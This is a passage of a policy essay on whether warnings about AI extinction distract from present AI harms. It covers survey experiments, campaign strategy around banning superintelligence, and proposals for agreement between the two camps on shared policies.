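An executive who says that AI might one day kill everyone can sound responsible without accepting any duty that costs money this year. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain why the industry is comfortable with this subject. Profits continue if AI stays under control, and they no longer matter if it escapes control and humanity dies out. Neither prospect threatens near-term revenue, whereas a company that has to disclose its training data may immediately face a copyright claim.

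Hanna and Bender's main example is from the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments to reduce the most significant risks. Hanna and Bender call these commitments "toothless" and say the executives hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones. Mitchell made a similar complaint about the pause letter, whose priorities she thought benefited the Future of Life Institute's own supporters. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, which objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate and shutting out other people.

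Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives dominate policy debates in many industries because they have money and power, and that they have usually played down risks, as tobacco and energy companies did. They also cite two events from 2024. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be strange if the company profited from fear of AI. Later that year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it could burden the state's AI companies.

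The veto weakens the critics' claim that rules about catastrophe suit the big companies, because a governor would not need to protect companies from a rule that suited them. But a company can prefer voluntary pledges to binding laws, whether those laws address present harms or future risks, and it can talk about extinction in general while resisting any particular duty. The events of 2024 fit that pattern fairly well, so the critics' claim seems stronger against pledges than against legislation.

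The argument from corporate interest can discredit people on either side, though a corporate tie does not make someone wrong. A company that wants no limits on its next model has every reason to tell a legislature to concentrate on something else. Nick Clegg, when he was Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that many predictions about its capabilities were speculative. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues), the best-developed essay on distraction, has a Google vice president among its four writers.

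### Who answers for the machine

The DAIR writers say that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They worry that phrases like "powerful digital minds" lead people to think about a machine's intentions when they should be thinking about the firm that built it and the organisation that bought it. The same language hides the workers. Gebru told TIME that many people like to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and she called this part of a "concerted effort to hide what's going on". According to Hanna and Bender, the hidden workers include contractors who compete worldwide for falling pay. They do repetitive and often traumatic work labelling data so that a model will not repeat the worst of what it has learned.

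In the Dutch benefits affair, it would have been harder to say who owed the parents anything if the tax office had managed to present its risk score as the decision of a machine that no one could understand.

But a belief that machines can act on their own does not have to excuse their owners. Many countries make the keeper of a dangerous animal liable because the animal may do things the keeper never intended. A court could treat an AI agent the same way, and the pause letter itself called for liability for harm that AI causes. Whether talk of machine minds makes the public or judges more lenient towards companies is a question of psychology. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the habit of treating AI as human, warns that organisations may overstate a system's independence and so obscure the human decisions behind it. The review calls for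 more empirical research on whether such language helps speculative fears to spread.

### The argument from finite attention

The charge of distraction is the most common of the four, and Richards and colleagues are unusual in explaining how it would work. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to pick priorities. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so public attention tends to concentrate on a few issues. If influential scientists declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as they did in May 2023, the attention and resources for it must come from other issues, most obviously current AI problems such as surveillance and biased decisions. Richards and colleagues point out that an asteroid could also wipe out humanity, yet societies spend little on deflecting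 one because they have more pressing things to do.

They give examples of how a rule could do this. If a funder makes researchers fill in questionnaires about how their work might contribute to human extinction, the researchers may spend less time asking whether their results are reproducible or whether their models reinforce social biases. Limits on the open release of models might help stop an autonomous system from spreading, but they could also hinder transparency and efforts to prevent monopolies.

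Richards and colleagues also claim that a focus on extinction impairs work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". They argue that a rogue superintelligence would have to take several steps, such as gaining control of weapons or manipulating people on a large scale, and that societies can block these steps by dealing with problems they already have. A law against autonomous weapons, for example, would be worth having even without the risk of extinction. Richards and colleagues do not want research on extinction to stop, however, and they think most people who raise the alarm are sincere. They also concede that the alarm may draw policymakers' attention to AI safety.

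The asymmetry is the weakest part of the essay. If attention is finite, work on biased hiring software takes time from the study of rogue AI just as much as the reverse. That loss would be harmless only if work on present problems reliably addressed the future ones too, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt that it would. They are not convinced that the checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists, because it would by definition be better than people at getting resources and at persuasion.

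Loi and colleagues reach the conclusion about resources by a different argument. They accept that work on accountability now and research on long-term safety could inform each other in theory. But they argue that this fails in practice when longtermists rely on calculations like Bostrom's, which no present injustice can outweigh, so one framework is "designed to override the other". They also notice a bias in which disasters get counted. Human rights violations could erode democracy, which could leave governments unable to cooperate against an existential threat, but this chain of events is hard to model and so tends to be left out. Their argument is good against people who rely on such calculations, but it doesn't address those who fear a catastrophe within their own lifetimes.

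*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to poorer countries. It does not play down existential risk entirely, but it questions why wealthy parties in the global North should get to call that risk the most important, when disinformation was already doing damage in Kenya before large language models arrived. On this view, neither side of the usual debate has thought much about AI's effects outside rich countries.

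### What alarming headlines do to readers

Whether warnings about future AI distract people from its present harms is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence goes against the critics. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples came from the survey platform Prolific and were balanced for gender and political ideology.

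The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the style the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

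The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P-value corrects for the researchers testing many hypotheses (they registered 69 in advance). By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Rating | Scale | Experiment | Effect (β) | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
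| | 1–10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven numbers for immediate harms is negative, though they should be negative if warnings about extinction distracted people from those harms. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe. In the first experiment, they also made people think it was more capable of immediate harm, which looks more like spillover than distraction. In every group of the third experiment, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

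The exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, the result narrowly missed significance. It disappeared in the larger third experiment, but that experiment had no British participants, so it could not have detected an effect confined to Britain. Chance is still the most likely explanation, given how many effects the researchers tested. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

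There are other reasons to treat the experiments with caution. Five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of prominent extinction warnings, so the experiments measured only the effect of a few more. Rating scales also don't make people choose between concerns. Someone can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a budget committee has to divide limited money between them.

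In a much smaller survey, a student on an AI safety course asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias in varying order. Those asked about safety first were no less concerned about bias, and they gave more support to policy against it (β = 0.23). Asking about bias first made no significant difference to views on safety. The results hint that thinking about safety can increase support for action on bias, but the sample is so small that they are little more than a reason to run a better study.

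### What moves people to act

A test from October 2025 did force people to choose between messages about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages were divided equally among six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

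Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, organisations that campaign or advise campaigners, and they wanted to find out how to mobilise the public. They take the risk of extinction seriously and say such warnings moved them to act, which is one reason to find the result more believable. But the result also supports a strategy that Seismic's earlier research already favoured. The method gives only relative scores, so the theme that came last might still persuade plenty of people who saw only that theme.

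They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the open letters and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The low interest in extinction weakens the distraction claim, because a subject that few people look up is unlikely to be crowding out others in the public mind. It also weakens the hope that fear of extinction will make people demand regulation in general. As far as these searches show, people became interested in regulation because of a present harm.

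Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to create demand for policies that would also reduce the larger risks. A present-harm critic might see this as an opportunity or as a takeover of their cause. The strategy puts harmed teenagers at the centre of the campaign, but partly as a means of reducing those larger risks, which could matter when campaigners have to decide which clauses of a bill to give up.

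### Legislative time, grants and staff

Critics who say that warnings about future AI distract from present harms are usually thinking of institutions, and public concern is a poor guide to how institutions spend their time. A voter can worry about present and future harms at once, but a committee that spends a day on rogue AI cannot use that day for hearings on welfare algorithms, even if every member cares about both.

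Loi and colleagues offer some evidence of where the resources have gone. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. In 2022 its technology policy fellowship placed a fellow, Max Katz, with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who was later one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy during 2023 and 2024. This shows that future-risk advocates have had money and access, but not that anyone else lost them. The $336 million might otherwise have gone to pandemics or malaria, and Loi and colleagues do not identify a bill or an inquiry that the senators dropped. Public money is a better place to look for displacement. Loi and colleagues mention a British research programme on alignment that several governments support, but they do not say what those governments would have funded instead.

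The evidence on the other side has the same gap. Swoboda and colleagues rely largely on Grunewald's check of policies, search interest and funding in 2023, when the argument was at its height. Grunewald found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown since the extinction warnings, and that AI ethics organisations were still getting grants. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave DAIR a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as more speculative dangers. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November did concentrate on existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues consider this natural for an international meeting, much as a climate summit spends little time on habitat loss.

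These examples are now dated. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and grants that a foundation approved in 2023 are weak evidence about 2026. Even at the time, the examples showed only that present harms kept their place on the agenda, not whether present harms would have had a bigger place without the warnings. A field can grow while its share of funding shrinks. Some legislators have at least been alert to the problem. A House of Lords report said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

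Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and well-known critic who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, has changed his mind about distraction. Responding to Hoes and Gilardi's paper, he said that he had been wrong about it and had thought so for more than a year. He separated the effect on individual opinions from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and did not think events had borne out the worry about coalitions either. His view, which is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, was that since the executive order the ethics and safety camps had often benefited from each other despite being generally unwilling to work together.

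Nobody appears to have measured whether warnings about future AI draw policy attention and funding away from present harms. A researcher could count committee hearings, staff posts and grants for each kind of harm before and after May 2023, and compare legislatures that took up a catastrophic-risk bill with similar ones that did not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) still lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. It cites Hoes and Gilardi's result alongside Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

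Such a count would not settle the argument, because "distraction" is partly a judgement about what deserves attention. Suppose every dollar spent on preventing extinction had been taken from work on discrimination. A critic who thinks the danger is imaginary would call that a waste, while someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten would say the money had gone where it was needed most, and might still think it was far too little.

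## The case for putting future catastrophe first

People who think governments do far too little to prevent an AI catastrophe have to decide whom to campaign with. Some want to campaign only about catastrophe, and they have better reasons than indifference to other people's problems. The clearest statement of this view comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worked on the subject for more than two decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and they answer objections on the book's website. The "it" in the title is superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

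### Why survival might come first

Extinction would end every other reform. A ban on discriminatory risk scores does good only while there are people for it to protect, so even someone who cares only about discrimination has a reason to want humanity to survive. This argument doesn't depend on Bostrom's calculations about future lives. If a discrimination bill fails, families may lose years they will never get back, but campaigners can try again, which would be impossible after extinction.

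Other reforms depend on human survival, but that is not quite enough to put preventing extinction first. The danger must also be likely and close. In *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school, which puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 50% or higher. That estimate is a judgement, not a measurement, and the case for priority weakens if the chance is lower. If it were one in a thousand, preventing extinction would still be worth a lot of money, but it would hardly justify setting other causes aside.

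Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is more pressing than engineered pandemics or nuclear war because so many people are paying to make it more powerful, whereas investors are not putting tens of billions of dollars into more dangerous viruses. They compare AI development to an imaginary nuclear industry in which power plants become more profitable the more their owners enrich the uranium, until at some unknown level the fuel ignites the atmosphere. Each company therefore has a reason to enrich its uranium a little further, even though nobody knows when to stop.

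If this is right, the order of reforms matters. A discrimination law passed in 2036 would still help people, but a ban on superintelligence would be useless once someone had built it. Slower AI development could also help other causes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that this would give society more time to solve the problems superintelligence brings, which his group lists as including concentrated power as well as loss of control.

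### A coalition with one demand

An international ban would need the support of governments that distrust each other and parties that agree on little. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore ask people to unite against superintelligence whatever their other views. They write that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity," and they reject suggestions for a simpler message against AI as a whole, with a strong stand against AI art and robotic weapons. They want room for people who disagree about AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars and AI in schools.

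Advocates of putting future catastrophe first take the Cold War as their model. East and West each considered the other a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear annihilation as a different kind of danger from ideological defeat. This let them set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on non-proliferation while remaining enemies. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the treaty it proposes to the defensive alliances that former rivals have formed against an urgent common threat. Climate campaigning is another precedent. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a diverse climate movement holds together because its members agree on one overall goal, which the people worried about AI lack.

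A single demand can be easier to pass than a package. Suppose 60 per cent of a legislature would back a ban on superintelligence, and 60 per cent would back each of two other AI measures. If these views were unrelated, only about 22 per cent would back all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). But legislators also trade votes, and one who badly wants part of a package may accept the rest. Adding a demand therefore shrinks a coalition only if it drives away more people than it attracts.

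Critics of AI's present harms could support rules on the pursuit of superintelligence without accepting anyone's theory of the future. The computer scientist Cal Newport might be one of them. His *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* blames the harms of large language models on "reckless experiments" by companies pursuing superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence can't be built would gain little from a ban on it, but could gain a good deal from rules that restrain attempts to build it. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, by ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such a ban, proposes rules of this kind. It calls on governments to license advanced AI development and make companies show, before they run a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities.

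The critics would not get support for their own causes. Yudkowsky and Soares urge people who care about other AI issues to work on them separately, but don't promise to help. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, reassures the other side that a ban "is not about AI in general", because AI is vital for defence, science and competitiveness. The draft bill that ControlAI has shown to congressional offices would let other AI development for defence continue. A campaigner against autonomous weapons who joined this coalition would therefore be helping to pass a law designed to leave military AI largely alone. A ban on superintelligence would also let the Dutch tax office keep using its risk score.

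The best evidence that the narrow demand can work comes from Britain. ControlAI campaigned on several subjects, including deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people), before deciding to concentrate on superintelligence and extinction. Experts had warned Gabriel Alfour, who devised the new approach, that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. But in little more than a year, he reports in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, ControlAI briefed over 150 lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign. In September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported similar efforts in the United States.

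One of Alfour's readers objected that the supporters included only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons. The reader looked up five of them and found little sign that superintelligence was a priority for any. The objection is fair, since signing a statement commits a politician to very little. Another reader accused ControlAI of campaigning against deepfakes in bad faith, as a way of slowing AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading, but any future-risk advocate who takes up a present harm may face the same suspicion. Present-harm critics might see this as a reason to keep the causes separate.

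Relying on a single message is also risky if the message comes to look wrong. A comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* warned that if alignment research appeared to make progress, whether or not it was real, MIRI could lose so much credibility that it could not turn to other AI risks.

### Stopping the race or winning it

Future-risk advocates disagree about whether to stop superintelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, divides them into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so its own company or country should build it first and do so safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it, because the result could be uncontrollable or tyrannical. Members of both camps signed the 2023 extinction statement. In October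 2025, a new statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Tegmark personally invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign it, and none did.

Camp A's strategy is an old one. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that people worried about AI kept founding AI companies and leading investment in them. They feared a race that would leave competitors time for only the most basic safety measures, whereas a single team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace and deploy nothing until it was confident. Camp A also has practical objections to a ban. Replying to Tegmark, one person, apparently an OpenAI employee, argued that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is and that a prohibition would drive its development into secrecy. Another respondent doubted that rival powers could enforce a treaty that broad.

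These arguments are serious, but it is hard to build an alliance with present-harm critics around them. To win, the careful developer needs more computing power, data and money than its rivals, and a government that won't slow it down. If it succeeds, a few people will control the most powerful technology ever made. The plan needs the mass data collection that the DAIR writers objected to, and it could greatly worsen the concentration of power they complained about.

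The camps also tend to want different kinds of rules. Tegmark finds that Camp A usually prefers voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender had already called toothless. Camp B usually prefers binding standards like those for medicines, where a company must satisfy independent experts before selling a product. Critics of the Dutch risk score could want the same burden of proof, though for different systems. Because Camp B mainly asks companies to stop doing something, people who object to those companies for other reasons can easily join in.

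The division is rough, as several of Tegmark's readers complained. Camp B includes people who never want superintelligence and people who would accept it once somebody can make it safe, although both make the same demand for now. Camp A could still agree with present-harm critics on smaller measures, such as requiring companies to disclose more. The line also blurred in September 2026, when, as Miotti recounts, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti thinks that would do nothing about extinction. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls but said the situation's urgency required practical solutions. Slowing the race among the same companies offers present-harm critics little unless the rules also cover products already on sale.

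### Becoming one party's cause

Even advocates who want to stop the race have reasons to avoid an alliance. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress, but between appearances she keeps posting about zoning reform. People would start to wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. The essay argues that climate activists contributed to the American right's hostility to climate policy in a similar way. Fossil fuel companies spent decades presenting climate change as a left-wing issue, and activists made this easier by taking sides on many other causes. Republicans hold the presidency until at least January 2029, so a movement that seems left-wing may make no progress when time is short.

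The essay mainly targets opinions on subjects like housing and immigration, and it doesn't rule out work on AI's other harms. Its worry applies to some of those harms more than others. *Texas Plows Ahead*, a newsletter post on a Texas bill against algorithmic discrimination, said it would be hard to write a law more at odds with the Republican Party's priorities. Harm to children divides the parties less. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties also warn about the power of a handful of AI companies.

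Advocates of a broader alliance answer that staying silent about people's present losses mostly keeps a movement small. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with constituencies that have power of their own. Silence hasn't kept the cause neutral either. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026 and has since announced legislation to ban superintelligence. In November 2026 the progressive news site Common Dreams published *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, also expects party conflict to reach the subject whatever campaigners do. He writes in *The Devil You Know* that as AI becomes more prominent, almost any issue in AI policy will meet vocal opposition from the other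 side. A movement that says nothing about jobs could therefore lose supporters without avoiding polarisation.

### Laws aimed at the wrong systems

The Texas bill also illustrates a second worry for people concerned about catastrophe, that broad rules can burden many firms without making the most dangerous systems safer. The original bill put duties on many developers besides those training the largest models, and it required organisations using high-risk systems to assess their impact every year (Fortune, 2025). *Texas Plows Ahead* objected that it would cover everything from linear regressions, which fit a line to data, to language models. The bill exempted small businesses, but a larger firm with a hiring tool would have had to do the paperwork. Its duties about discrimination, manipulation and personal data would not have stopped a laboratory from training a more dangerous frontier model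 (one of the most capable models at a given time). A present-harm critic would say that covering simple software is the point, since the Dutch model was fairly simple too. Legislators later replaced the duty of care on discrimination with a brief ban that depends on intent, according to *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*.

The blogger Andy Masley, who is worried about advanced AI, thinks local opposition to data centres mostly moves them elsewhere. He cites Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Frontier training happens on perhaps a dozen campuses, and as far as Masley knows, no local campaign has blocked one of them. The bans may instead make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users. He is more worried that voters will think a politician who supports a ban has dealt with AI,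 and lose interest in rules for the models themselves.

Yet the data-centre meetings attract more of the public than campaigns on extinction risk do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the roughly 300 people at the biggest protest so far by PauseAI, a group campaigning on extinction risk, with the 1,800 who signed a petition that stopped a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town. Signing is much easier than marching, so the comparison favours the petition. The post also describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100 and human extinction scored 14, the lowest score. This agrees with the American message test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

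McCoy argues that Congress is bound to pass AI laws and that the groups that take part will shape them. If so, future-risk advocates who stay away make a poorly targeted law more likely. The post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a hopeful precedent. The Act grew out of public anger at what social media had shown a girl called Molly Russell before her death, and the regulator can now extend its codes without new legislation. But protecting children online is very different from controlling how companies train frontier models, and a law passed for the first purpose may never serve the second.

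### Access to governments and laboratories

The third worry is that a mass movement could weaken the influence the field already has. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that this influence rests mainly on credibility with policymakers and the public's real but vague support for regulation. Officials would judge careful researchers by the loudest protesters, and they might dismiss public concern as manufactured by wealthy funders. Other causes, from discrimination to the environment, might also take over the movement. Transformer describes a case that shows why organisations are nervous. The Center for AI Safety hired the campaigner John Sherman to run its public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down the laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the language.

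Access to the laboratories matters most to Camp A because its plan depends on them. Tegmark says someone at a leading company told him they would sign the 2025 statement but feared for their career, although OpenAI insisted in reply that no employee would suffer for signing. MIRI wants to stop the laboratories from building superintelligence, so it has less to lose by offending them.

Access to governments has not achieved much by itself either. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares report that various officials in Washington share their concerns but can't solve the problem unless far more officials get involved, at home and abroad. Working in private has also made outsiders suspicious. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, insularity was one of the main complaints. Transformer points out that the field includes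 few of the people AI already hurts, such as women in nonconsensual deepfakes and content moderators in Nairobi. McCoy expects the people most affected to fight hardest, but they have little reason to trust a campaign that leaves their losses for others to address.

People already harmed by AI may also distrust a campaign that takes up their losses for tactical reasons. Sherman, whose main concern is extinction, calls worries about children and data centres "side roads" to his destination, and a parent might dislike that description.

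A group can campaign on one demand and still openly support other people's causes. ControlAI has signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside trade unions and religious groups. The declaration's 34 principles include labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. Yudkowsky and Soares's rule allows this, because they object only to making support for such causes a condition of opposing superintelligence. If ControlAI asks critics of present harms to support a ban, they could reasonably ask for its help with a labelling law in return.

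## The case for agreeing on policies while disagreeing about reasons

Present-harm critics and future-risk advocates sometimes already want the same law, so neither side has to trade votes to get it. By contrast, a campaigner who backs a labelling law only to win votes for a ban on superintelligence has made a trade, and may not care about labels at all. Several academics think the two sides should look for laws they both want and put off the argument about extinction. They borrowed the idea from American legal theory, where scholars have to explain how judges work with colleagues whose basic values they reject.

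### How judges agree without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorized agreement". In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), a series of lectures at Harvard, he noted that judges on the same court may disagree deeply about liberty, equality or the purpose of punishment, but they have to decide many cases, often quickly, and keep working together. He thought they usually managed this by agreeing on who should win and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without trying to settle their deeper disagreements. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he added that when judges disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

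Legislation often works the same way. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because they want stable ecosystems, and others because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all support the same law without settling which reason is right.

Sunstein's most detailed example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write sentencing guidelines for federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence of how small differences in punishment affected crime. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences. Sunstein admits that this may have built old prejudices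 into the new rules. An agreement about AI could have the same defect, because people who agree can all be wrong.

The idea resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Rawls thought that people with incompatible moral or religious doctrines could each accept the same principles of justice for reasons within their own doctrine. In both cases people keep their own reasons, but Sunstein says the two ideas are "far from the same". Rawls was more interested in how people who disagree about particular cases can agree on abstractions, while Sunstein was more interested in the reverse. In AI policy, many people already agree on abstractions such as "responsible AI", but agreement on the text of a bill is much harder to find.

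A narrow agreement is also easier on the losers. When a court rules on narrow grounds, the losing side loses only that case. The court has not rejected their whole outlook, and they may win the next one. This could matter a good deal to critics who see talk of extinction as a threat to their cause, because they could support a bill that some future-risk advocates also want without endorsing those advocates' beliefs.

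But Sunstein was thinking mainly of judges. He accepts that politics is different, because politicians and campaigners may appeal to deep theories, and such theories helped drive the women's and environmental movements. Although a committee can agree on a clause without discussing the reasons behind it, a mass campaign probably can't recruit anyone without giving reasons, because people usually want to know what they are marching for.

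### Two conditions for setting the argument aside

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed applying Sunstein's idea to AI. Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI while she worked on the paper, and Maas was at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. They assumed that a community has much more influence on policy when it presents a united front, and warned that public quarrels might lead policymakers to treat the two sides as rival interest groups. Policymakers saw such a quarrel two years later, in the pause letter and the DAIR reply.

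Their evidence for the value of unity comes from the history of other technologies. Nanotechnology researchers divided publicly in the early 2000s, above all in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, and missed a chance to work together on responsible development. Biologists did better at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s also did better. They kept to a few concrete goals, built links with officials and with Soviet scientists, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty.

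Three selected cases can't show that unity caused the successes. The missile case is also an odd precedent for agreement without shared reasons, because the scientists involved shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked and persuaded officials to adopt it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Stix and Maas mention only briefly, is a better precedent.

They set two conditions for an incompletely theorized agreement. The underlying disagreement must be fairly hard to resolve, either because nothing is likely to settle it soon or because people lack the time and capacity to argue it through. The two sides must also share practical problems that urgently need to be dealt with.

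The dispute over how likely a catastrophe is seems to meet the intractability condition. As Stix and Maas point out, people can disagree about what the evidence means as well as how much of it there is. One person sees a failure in today's systems as a small version of a later disaster, while another thinks the comparison is unwarranted. Five years later, the two sides disagreed in much the same way about the break-in at Hugging Face, drawing different lessons from the same facts.

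Other parts of the disagreement are easier to resolve. Hoes and Gilardi were able to test, at least for individual opinions, whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. If everyone had agreed in 2021 to stop discussing that question, the critics might still be relying on a claim that the evidence doesn't support. The two sides therefore have reason to ask which disagreements to set aside, instead of setting aside all of them.

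Stix and Maas also acknowledge that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent. Someone who thinks policy can wait has no reason to end the debate early, though that view was easier to hold in 2021 than it is now.

### Four places to start

Stix and Maas suggest four areas where the two sides might back the same policies. One is the culture of AI research, where new norms could lead researchers to think harder about misuse before they publish. Some people would want this because new language models can spread misinformation or help criminals exploit vulnerable people, and others because they fear the open development of much more advanced systems. But the agreement might break down if more care means publishing fewer models, since Richards and colleagues have objected to limits on open release.

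Another area is international regulation of military AI, on which activists, lawyers and institutions from both sides had already worked together for years. They included the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter. But not all future-risk advocates want this regulation. ControlAI, for example, is willing to leave most military AI alone.

Stix and Maas also propose measures against AI-generated disinformation, arguing that both sides need a society in which people can make informed decisions. This argument is plausible, but it describes a goal rather than a specific policy. Someone could pursue that goal by labelling synthetic media, funding local newspapers or making platforms delete false posts, and people who share it may well disagree about forced deletion. The proposal needs a specific measure such as watermarking, which the pause letter and the DAIR reply both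 supported.

The remaining area is personal autonomy. Companies and governments can use AI to watch people and steer their behaviour without telling them, and Stix and Maas suggest restricting such tools or holding their operators accountable. Critics of present harms already object to this kind of surveillance. Advocates focused on future risks worry about value lock-in, in which one generation uses technology to fix its values in place indefinitely. The two sides' reasons may be closer here than in the other three areas, because both fear that a few people will have hidden control over everyone else. A law that forced a welfare agency to disclose how it profiles claimants would help the claimants now and make a future government's use of such tools a little easier to challenge.

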